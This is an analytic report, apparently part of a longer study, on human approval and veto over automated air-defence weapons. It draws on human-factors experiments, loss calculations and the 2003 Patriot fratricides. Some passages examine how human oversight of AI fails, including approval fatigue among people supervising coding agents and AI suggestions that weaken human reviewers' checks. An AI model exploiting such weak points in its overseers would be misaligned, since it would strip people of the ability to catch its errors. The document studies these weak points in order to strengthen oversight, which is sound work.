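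Approval is therefore feasible when a person can check every target, one by one, within the window. Bomb disposal and mine clearance nearly always meet that condition. So do sentry guns facing someone on foot, slow drones that arrive one at a time and are detected kilometres away, and small numbers of subsonic missiles. The Red Sea captains' figures suggest that approval is also possible against a single ballistic missile if the crew has rehearsed the decision. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer this kind of active consent unless almost no time remains, because it keeps operators engaged.

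In a dense raid, people have time to judge some targets but not all, so the most they can manage is a veto. Mortar fire is a borderline case. In seven seconds, a person may have time to stop the guns if a friendly helicopter has just taken off, but not to assess several rounds separately.

Some defences have to act before anyone can judge what is happening, as automatic ground collision avoidance does. These include defences against a rocket at 150 metres, a cruise missile within range of a ship's last-resort gun, or a small drone that appears at the last moment. Verney and Vinçotte, who worked for Airbus, accept rule-based machine control in such situations in *Human-On-the-Loop* (2021), for a limited time and after extensive testing, but want it to remain exceptional. People can still set the limits and decide when to switch the system on. For example, a tank crew might turn off its defence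 while friendly infantry are walking alongside.

The same battery can move between these categories in one night, and commanders can influence which one applies. Raising the ship's radar from 20 metres to 80 would extend the window for the supersonic missile from 16 seconds to about 37. Ukraine's acoustic sensors and shared digital map also give its crews earlier warning. The speed of the threat is a poor reason to give up human approval if a higher radar, more sensors or a second operator would provide enough time for it.

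## Experiments on whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

Extra seconds help only if the operator uses them to notice that the machine is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person doesn't act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A system that fires unless the operator vetoes it can destroy a mislabeled helicopter after an error of omission, whereas one that needs approval does so only if the operator makes an error of commission. Having to press a button may make people think harder, but few experiments have compared the two arrangements directly. Many have measured how often people miss or repeat a machine's mistakes.

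### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a desktop flight simulator, in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and fixed faults. Participants had to catch any faults the routine missed. Of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period, the routine caught 14 for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

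After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a steady success rate caught roughly a third of its misses, while those whose routine had a changing success rate caught about four-fifths. The first group seem to have checked less once the routine's behaviour became predictable. Trust in a good machine can't fully explain the difference, because a steady rate did harm even when it was low.

When watching the gauges was the only task, however, participants caught nearly all of the machine's mistakes, and changes in its reliability made no difference. In this experiment, participants became complacent only when they had other things to do. An air-defence officer who also answers the radio and briefs a commander is therefore at greater risk of complacency than a guard watching a single screen, though the guard is still subject to the vigilance decrement.

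The routine failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than any army would accept from a weapon. The experiment can't show how people respond to the first failure after six months without one, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better. The participants could also see each fault on the gauges, whereas an air-defence operator often can't see a fault directly.

### Wrong advice about missiles

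The US Navy wanted a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to divert, perhaps from more than a hundred. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend a missile.

Seventy engineering students trained for an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz went on to the experiment. Each student made two decisions by circling an answer on a printed table of missiles and targets. For one decision, the table also had symbols that ranked the three possible missiles. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice because they had received a piece of intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account.

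Students decided significantly faster with the computer's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, but their answers were no more accurate overall. Those given a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those given a correct one (p ≈ 0.02). In response, Cummings and Guerlain had the computer find every missile that could reach the target but recommend none, leaving the choice to the operator.

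That was a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is thin. Students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to weigh, so their problem may have been harder. The statistical test was meant for paired answers, but different students received the right and wrong recommendations. The experiment compared advice with no advice and did not include a veto, so it can't show whether approval or a veto leads to more automation bias.

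*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes a little closer to testing whether supervisors catch mistakes. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. This fits Cowen and Williams's view that active consent keeps operators engaged, but it doesn't show that pilots would notice if the computer picked the wrong target.

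Better evidence of automation bias comes from airline pilots. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave pilots in a simulator computer advice on dealing with ice on the aircraft. As Cummings and Guerlain recount, pilots with correct advice did better than pilots without any, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that, unless the software is perfectly reliable, it should present the facts and leave the action to the pilot. In air defence, this would mean displaying a track's speed, height and identity signals instead of a prompt to fire. But the operator would then need longer to decide, and may have only 16 seconds.

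### Taking over when the machine fails

Operators who only watch can also lose situation awareness, which human-factors researchers divide into perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people solve navigation problems with the help of an expert system that then failed. Those who had understood less of the situation while the system worked took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from doing the task to watching.

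In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether the pattern was general. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of a given stage or took over a later one, such as choosing the action as well as analysing the information. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of 1 means the outcome rose consistently as automation increased, and −1 means it fell consistently.

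| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus improved routine work and harmed recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. It was strongest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. That is almost the line between a person who decides and a person who holds a veto, so the finding supports requiring human approval. The support is weaker than the −0.90 suggests, because that figure is the average of only two experiments. The other four that crossed the line did not measure recovery.

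Tau also measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so nobody can convert −0.34 into a number of missed threats. "Recovery" here means doing the job by hand after a complete breakdown. A crew knows when its fire-control computer has crashed, but it may not notice when a computer that is running normally has mislabeled one aircraft. The result for situation awareness is more relevant to the mislabeling case because it includes people who followed wrong advice or missed a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. However, it is weaker and varied more between experiments.

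Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the effect applies to complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in those four the trade-off hardly appeared. They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automated procedures did not affect the operators' performance, but improved their situation awareness.

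In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to a later paper by Jamieson and Skraaning. They argued that its simulation and measures were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The critics are right that the meta-analysis is based mostly on experiments with students. But Jamieson and Skraaning list five experiments with professionals or military personnel, and only one, with air traffic controllers, has a result for recovery after a breakdown. It found no effect. The other four, including the nuclear experiment, have no result for recovery. So there is good evidence that automation needn't confuse trained people while it works, but almost none on how well they take over when it fails.

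### What people know about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined whether knowing more about AI keeps people from trusting it too much. They ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answers.

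In Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If knowledge of AI caused these differences, a one-hour briefing could make new operators more trusting without making them more careful. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, and people who know about AI differ in many other ways. The survey also included few experts. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, though the measure of background also counted experience and familiarity.

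Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In easy rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

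That gap is large, but military training may not have caused it. The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets scored 77 percent. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which helps, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

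They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is probably misleading. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, not only those where the AI contradicted the cadet. Many of the "rejections" may have been cadets keeping answers that were already right.

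Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told it was still in development, a result that bears on how armies describe their machines to operators. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be in real life if the testing were sound. But in the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so paying attention to the description didn't help cadets catch errors.

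### Overseeing robots, cars and coding agents

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied how people supervise a robot vehicle that carries supplies. The 33 participants watched simulated drives in which a small drone scouted about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle stopped where a parked truck or a pile of logs might be blocking the road. In one mission it then prompted the participant to choose whether it should carry on or hand over control, while in the other it made this decision automatically and the participant could not intervene.

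In the trials Andersson and Othman analysed, the road was always clear, but the drone's picture sometimes showed an obstacle. Participants were more likely to take over when the two views conflicted, though they didn't take significantly longer to decide. They also felt more responsible when the vehicle asked them, but didn't report more mental effort.

This is mildly encouraging for approval, since a sense of responsibility is part of what its supporters want. However, the experiment tested responses to false warnings from the drone and never gave anyone the chance to correct the vehicle's own mistake. Taking over also had no drawback because the scene ended as soon as the participant chose, whereas needless stops would matter a good deal to a medic waiting for supplies.

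Researchers have studied supervision more in partly automated cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that the findings are mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Drivers also have the advantage of seeing the road for themselves.

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little guidance, face a problem closer to an operator's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review reports of "approval fatigue", in which users who get repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. This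 is a position paper that collects other people's findings, so it gives no rate of missed errors. But these are skilled people doing their own jobs, so their shortcuts are harder to dismiss than those of students with a paper table.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision requires. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had begun using software to mark possible growths during bowel examinations. Doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those examined without it afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If the software was responsible, the doctors had become worse at finding by themselves what a machine might miss. An air-defence crew that almost never identifies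 an aircraft without help could lose the same ability.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Experiencing a machine's failures during training gets people to check its work more than being warned that it can fail. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the computer could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting a new one. This training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and the people who checked least were the most likely to follow a false diagnosis. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation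 bias. Both findings could hold if training makes people check more of the evidence but not all of it.

Another option is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tried this in 1996 with much the same flight simulator as before. Participants caught few of the automatic routine's failures in the first 40 minutes, then monitored the engine gauges without it for ten minutes. When the routine resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures, and the improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, about 40 minutes. An air-defence battery could easily do this on a quiet night by hiding the software's labels for ten minutes an hour and having the crew identify aircraft themselves, but it would be reckless to do so during a raid.

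Displays of the machine's confidence have also helped professionals. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with software that advised on icing. Half knew only how reliable the software was overall, and the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Such displays help only if the software becomes less confident when it is likely to be wrong. The image-recognition networks that Scharre describes were almost certain about meaningless patterns, so displaying their confidence would have made matters worse.

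The evidence on accountability is mixed. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of omission and commission if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in an earlier experiment, telling 25 airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A commander who tells operators they will answer for every shot can't count on them to check the automation better.

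Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. Screeners learn afterwards that it was a test. In laboratory work, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the pictures contained a tool, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

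In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through later stretches with few targets and no feedback. The benefit lasted within the experiment, but it is unclear whether it would last for weeks. It came from a greater willingness to report a target rather than a better ability to detect one, so it also brings more false alarms. Airports insert test threats into far fewer than half their bags, which probably makes the benefit smaller. They also cannot directly measure how many more real bombs their screeners catch, because real bombs are so rare.

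A battery could do something similar by inserting a fake track of a friendly aircraft mislabeled as "hostile." On live equipment, the software would have to make it impossible to fire at the fake track. Crews would also have to treat every odd track as real, because an officer who gets used to dismissing odd tracks as tests is worse off than one who was never tested.

### From students to trained crews

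Training doesn't eliminate complacency or automation bias. The review that doubted the value of practice found both in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, so a second operator may make the same mistake as the first. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that badly designed interfaces contribute to automation bias even in pilots. But the cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the public, and the nuclear operators coped well with more automation.

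Readers can reasonably apply the direction of most of these findings to real crews, but not the percentages. A real crew knows its equipment, follows procedures and has much more reason to care than a student answering questions in an experiment, which should improve its performance. But it also gets tired, may be frightened, and works with a machine that may have been right for months. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences in air defence.

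A military can measure how often its own crews catch a machine's mistakes. Aegis crews already rehearse with the weapons disabled, and instructors could add mislabeled aircraft to these rehearsals without saying when. If a crew caught 14 out of 20, or 70 percent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent because there were so few trials. Catching 140 out of 200 would narrow that range to 63 to 76 percent. Spreading the 200 over several months would keep the errors rare enough to surprise people and show whether the effect of any new training was wearing off.

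## Calculating when a human check improves the outcome

A crew that catches 70 percent of a machine's mistakes may still do more harm than good, because an operator who can stop wrong shots will also stop some right ones. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) decide whether a person or a machine should handle this kind of task by combining each one's rates of misses and false alarms with how serious those errors are and the probability of a failure. A similar calculation shows when a machine does better with an operator's veto than without one.

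### Wrong shots and missed threats

Suppose software marks a track as hostile, and the weapon will fire unless the operator stops it. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the track is not hostile;
- *d*, the chance that the operator stops a wrong engagement;
- *f*, the chance that the operator stops a right one;
- *A*, the cost of a wrong engagement;
- *B*, the cost of a threat let through.

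Assume that every engagement succeeds, so no threat survives once the weapon fires at it. Without an operator, the average loss per track is *pA*. With a veto, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*A* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. The veto therefore helps when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

*p* · *d* · *A* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

For example, suppose *d* is 0.5, *f* is 0.02, and the software marks 1,000 tracks as hostile. If *p* is 0.01, ten of them are not hostile. The operator saves five of those but also lets through about 20 of the 990 real threats, so the veto helps only if *A* is at least about four times *B*. If *p* is 0.10, the operator saves 50 and lets through 18, so the veto helps if *A* is more than about 0.36 times *B*.

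The experiments on complacency and automation bias mostly concern *d*, but *f* matters just as much. If a nervous operator stopped 10 percent of correct engagements instead of 2 percent, the threshold at *p* = 0.01 would rise from about 4 to about 20. Training that makes operators more suspicious could raise both *d* and *f*, so instructors need to measure both.

Dropping the assumption that every engagement succeeds doesn't change the threshold if interceptors miss hostile and friendly objects equally often, because both sides of the inequality shrink by the same proportion. But a friendly pilot who doesn't expect an attack may be easier to hit than a manoeuvring missile, which would make the veto more valuable.

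*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) provides a rare example with real costs, from an Israeli cheese factory. When an alert indicates that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. Walking over to check a true alert delays production and costs 750 shekels. The operators estimated that, without the alert, they would be right 90 percent of the time about whether a tank was empty.

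If they checked whenever they doubted an alert, they would save about 1.1 shekels per alert (0.00025 × 0.9 × 5,040) and lose about 75 (0.99975 × 0.1 × 750). They should therefore press the button every time, even when they doubt the alert.

### When time runs out

Let *q* be the chance that the decision window closes before the operator decides. Under approval, the weapon then doesn't fire. Under veto, it does. If operators who do decide in time are equally accurate under both arrangements, the difference in average loss comes entirely from the cases where they don't:

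loss under approval − loss under veto = *q* × [(1 − *p*)*B* − *pA*]

Approval is better than veto only if *A* is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times *B*. *A* must therefore exceed 99 times *B* when *p* is 0.01, and 9 times *B* when *p* is 0.10. On these assumptions, *q* affects the size of the difference between the two arrangements but not which one is better.

It does affect whether approval is better than having no operator. The table shows the ratio *A*/*B* above which each arrangement is better than an unsupervised machine, with *d* and *f* as before.

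| Chance that time runs out | Veto, *p* = 0.01 | Approval, *p* = 0.01 | Veto, *p* = 0.10 | Approval, *p* = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 13 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 21 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 67 | 0.36 | 6.1 |

The thresholds for veto don't change, because an operator who runs out of time leaves the machine's decision as it was. But if *A* is ten times *B* and *p* is 0.01, requiring approval does more harm than leaving the machine unsupervised when time runs out in more than about 3 percent of engagements.

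If approval makes operators more careful, *q* can also change which form of supervision is better. Suppose operators catch 60 percent of wrong engagements under approval and 50 percent under veto, with the other numbers unchanged. Approval is then better than veto only if time runs out in fewer than about 1.1 percent of engagements. A crew facing one slow drone at a time might stay below that rate, but a crew in a dense raid would not.

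Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyses an engine failure during take-off in more detail. Pilots must abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below a critical speed and otherwise continue. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, understand it, decide and start to slow down. Inagaki calculated the expected losses, allowing for false alerts and hesitant pilots, and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached that speed and the pilot may hesitate. This result supports designing batteries that can move from human approval to human veto as the time available shrinks.

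Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, which compared approval with a timed veto. The veto gave the shortest expected completion time, but operators had the least mental workload when the computer acted first and informed them afterwards. The best arrangement therefore depended on whether the designers wanted to minimise time or workload.

### Measuring the operator's share of a decision

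An operator can improve the average result while having little influence on most decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence, which they call causal responsibility. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has none. If *Y* is the machine's classification of a track and *Z* is whether the weapon fires, the operator's share of responsibility is:

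Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's classification. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is zero. Suppose the machine marks half of all tracks as hostile. An operator who reverses 1 percent of both its hostile and its non-hostile classifications has a share of about 8 percent, and one who reverses 10 percent of each has a share of about 47 percent.

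Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified autonomous weapon with a perfectly rational operator. The operator's share fell below 20 percent once the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from other objects, was more than twice the operator's. Approval and veto received the same score because the operator had the same information and the final say in both, and the calculation ignored time. Leaving out time is a serious omission for air defence, where approval and veto differ most when time runs out.

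The measure also does not show whether the operator's influence is good. An operator who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would have a share of 100 percent. One who intervened once in 1,000 engagements would have a tiny share, even if that intervention saved an airliner. A regulator who required a minimum share could therefore end up rewarding unnecessary intervention.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested how closely people match the theory. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed an automatic classifier's classification of the item. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for some students and hard for others, and each student worked with both an accurate classifier and a poor one.

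The students' actual share of the decision was fairly close to the theoretical optimum in most combinations. The exception was students with hard rectangles and an accurate classifier, who should have contributed 12 percent of the decision but contributed 46 percent. Their sensitivity was 2.0 with the classifier's help, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to follow the classifier's light every time. In a second experiment, 30 other students in the same situation contributed 43 percent.

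With those students supervising it, the machine did better than a person alone but worse than the machine alone. The students interfered too much, whereas people in experiments on automation bias usually interfere too little. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. The students may also have interfered more because they had their own evidence in front of them, which an air-defence operator often lacks.

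The students then rated their own contribution. Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the average rating correlated closely with the measured share (*r* = 0.94). The correlation is between six averages, so it doesn't show that individual students judged their own share accurately. Their ratings also depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on what they had contributed. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that people without a meaningful choice felt a weaker causal link to a crash than people who had such a choice.

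Onlookers can hold an operator far more responsible than the calculation implies. Douer and colleagues calculated that the cheese factory's operator had a causal responsibility of zero, since the best policy was to obey every alert. Yet the shift supervisor held an operator who had obeyed a false alert fully responsible for the lost milk, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed. Most of the employees surveyed also approved of an operator who went to check an alert that proved to be true, although checking loses money on average. Only five employees answered, so the evidence is anecdotal, but operators who expect such judgements have a good reason to intervene too often.

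Investigators of a single event need to separate the decision from its result. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example in which a system reports a signal, but the operator's own evidence points strongly the other way. Given both sources, the chance that the signal is real is only 8 percent. The operator rejects it, but the signal turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer attribute 79 percent of the information behind the decision to the operator, but rate the decision as entirely reasonable.

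### Errors that people and machines share

The value of *d* should be how often the operator is right about the tracks that the software got wrong, not the operator's general accuracy, because those tracks may be hard for people too. Suppose a crew recognises 90 percent of friendly aircraft overall, but only 30 percent of those the software mislabels, because most of them have broken transponders and are flying unusual routes. At *p* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.02, the correct *d* of 0.3 justifies a veto only once *A* is 6.6 times *B*, whereas using 0.9 would put that threshold at 2.2 times.

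In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues found a similar gap in a different field. An AI model and panels of three people answered 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan was unsafe. The panels were right on 62.5 percent of all questions, but on only 36.7 percent of those the AI got wrong. When panels could see up to three answers suggested by the AI, with reasons, that figure fell to 20.6 percent.

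The suggestions also made panels less likely to be wrong where the AI was right. In the terms used above, *d* fell from 0.37 to 0.21 and *f* from about 0.24 to 0.16. If the panel's answer always replaced the AI's, the threshold for *A* would rise from about 1.2 times *B* to 1.5, so the suggestions made the panels a slightly worse check. Shi and colleagues chose questions that are difficult for AI, and they caution that comparing the panels doesn't establish cause and effect. The percentages don't apply to radar tracks, but they are a good reason to test crews on mistakes the machine actually makes.

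A person checking a machine can be more independent than two machines or two people checking each other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition networks classify 4,800 images. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a network's, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. They also showed mathematically that when a person and a machine are about equally accurate, a higher correlation between them makes the pair less accurate.

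*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that researchers must measure whether a human reviewer is independent of a machine, and that a badly organised review easily destroys this independence. A battery could preserve some independence by hiding the software's label until the operator has recorded a judgement, or by giving the operator a separate source of information, such as a telephone line to air traffic control. Both methods take time, so they may raise *q* as well as *d*.

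### Choosing *p*, *A* and *B*

The same software can have very different values of *p* in different places. Suppose it marks 99 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of friendly ones as hostile. On a quiet coast with 100 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, about half of the tracks it marks as hostile are friendly. In a mass raid with ten hostile drones for every friendly aircraft, about one in 1,000 marked tracks is friendly. With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.02, a veto helps on the coast if *A* is more than 0.04 times *B*, but in the raid only if *A* is more than about 40 times *B*.

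A raid also raises *q*, so the case for approval is weakest when the battery is busiest. But *p* can rise again within minutes if the defenders' own fighters join the battle, and an enemy who knows the rules may fly to resemble friendly traffic. A value of *p* from last month's records may then be badly wrong.

Commanders already adjust for such changes, usually without an equation. Army Study Guide lists three settings for air-defence weapons. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. A commander who moves from free to tight accepts more missed threats in return for fewer wrong engagements. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows senior commanders to delegate authority over these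 settings, so an officer fairly close to the fighting may make that decision.

*A* and *B* are moral judgements, so they can't be measured. If only deaths counted and the software might mistake an airliner carrying 150 people for a drone that would kill one person, *A* would be 150 times *B*, and approval would be better than veto even at *p* = 0.01. If it might instead mistake a friendly jet with a crew of two for a missile that would kill 100 sailors, *A* would be one-fiftieth of *B*, and even a veto would do more harm than good at *p* = 0.10. In practice, *A* is an average over everything the software might mistake for a threat, including birds, where the only loss is an interceptor.

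Many people would reject a simple count of deaths. They may think it worse to kill one's own pilot than to fail to stop an enemy from killing someone. Someone who agrees with the Red Cross about death by algorithm would count every killing that no person decided on as an additional harm, even if it was lawful, and the inequality has no term for that harm. A government might also accept a higher average loss to make a catastrophic mistake less likely. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for choosing between people and machines.

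Analysts can leave the ratio open and report the value at which the answer changes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) did this for judges and a computerised risk score used in courts. It found the judges' decisions preferable to the score alone if a false positive was at least about as bad as a false negative. An air force could do the same for each battery, and the officials who answer for its mistakes could then decide whether their own ratio is above or below that value.

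## What air-defence accidents show about supervision

To do that calculation, officials need to know how often operators stop a wrong shot in combat. The most detailed public evidence comes from accidents, where investigators have reconstructed what the crew saw, what the software displayed and who decided to fire. This evidence is useful for understanding how supervision fails, but not for estimating how often it fails.

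### The British Tornado, March 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that a human must approve each engagement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode but can only veto engagements in its automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

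At 02:48 local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an electronic identity request, called IFF (identification friend or foe), and got no reply. The crew fired, in compliance with the rules for self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

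Several faults had to coincide. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending Tornado met them, because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably from a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about nearby air traffic.

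The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not spotting false alarms. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. An uncrewed battery, like Arkin's robot at the checkpoint, could have waited without putting a crew at risk, but people who think a missile is heading for them have a strong reason to fire.

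The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. The gap matters because someone could have radioed the neighbouring battery within a minute to ask about friendly jets, whereas in ten seconds the crew could do little more than read the symbol.

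### The Navy jet and the launchers on standby

On March 25, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, which led the pilot to mistake the battery for an enemy missile site and fire on it.

By then, commanders had begun to put Patriot launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status, so the commanders had in effect improvised a form of approval. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each shot.

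It failed on April 2, when electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending, according to Hawley, only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked onto a Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

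The safeguard depended on the command "ready", which the tactical director used to mean "prepare" but which caused the equipment to fire. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe that the Army added later. It has the same effect as standby, but operators must explicitly consent to engage each track. With it on, the tactical director's order would have been harmless.

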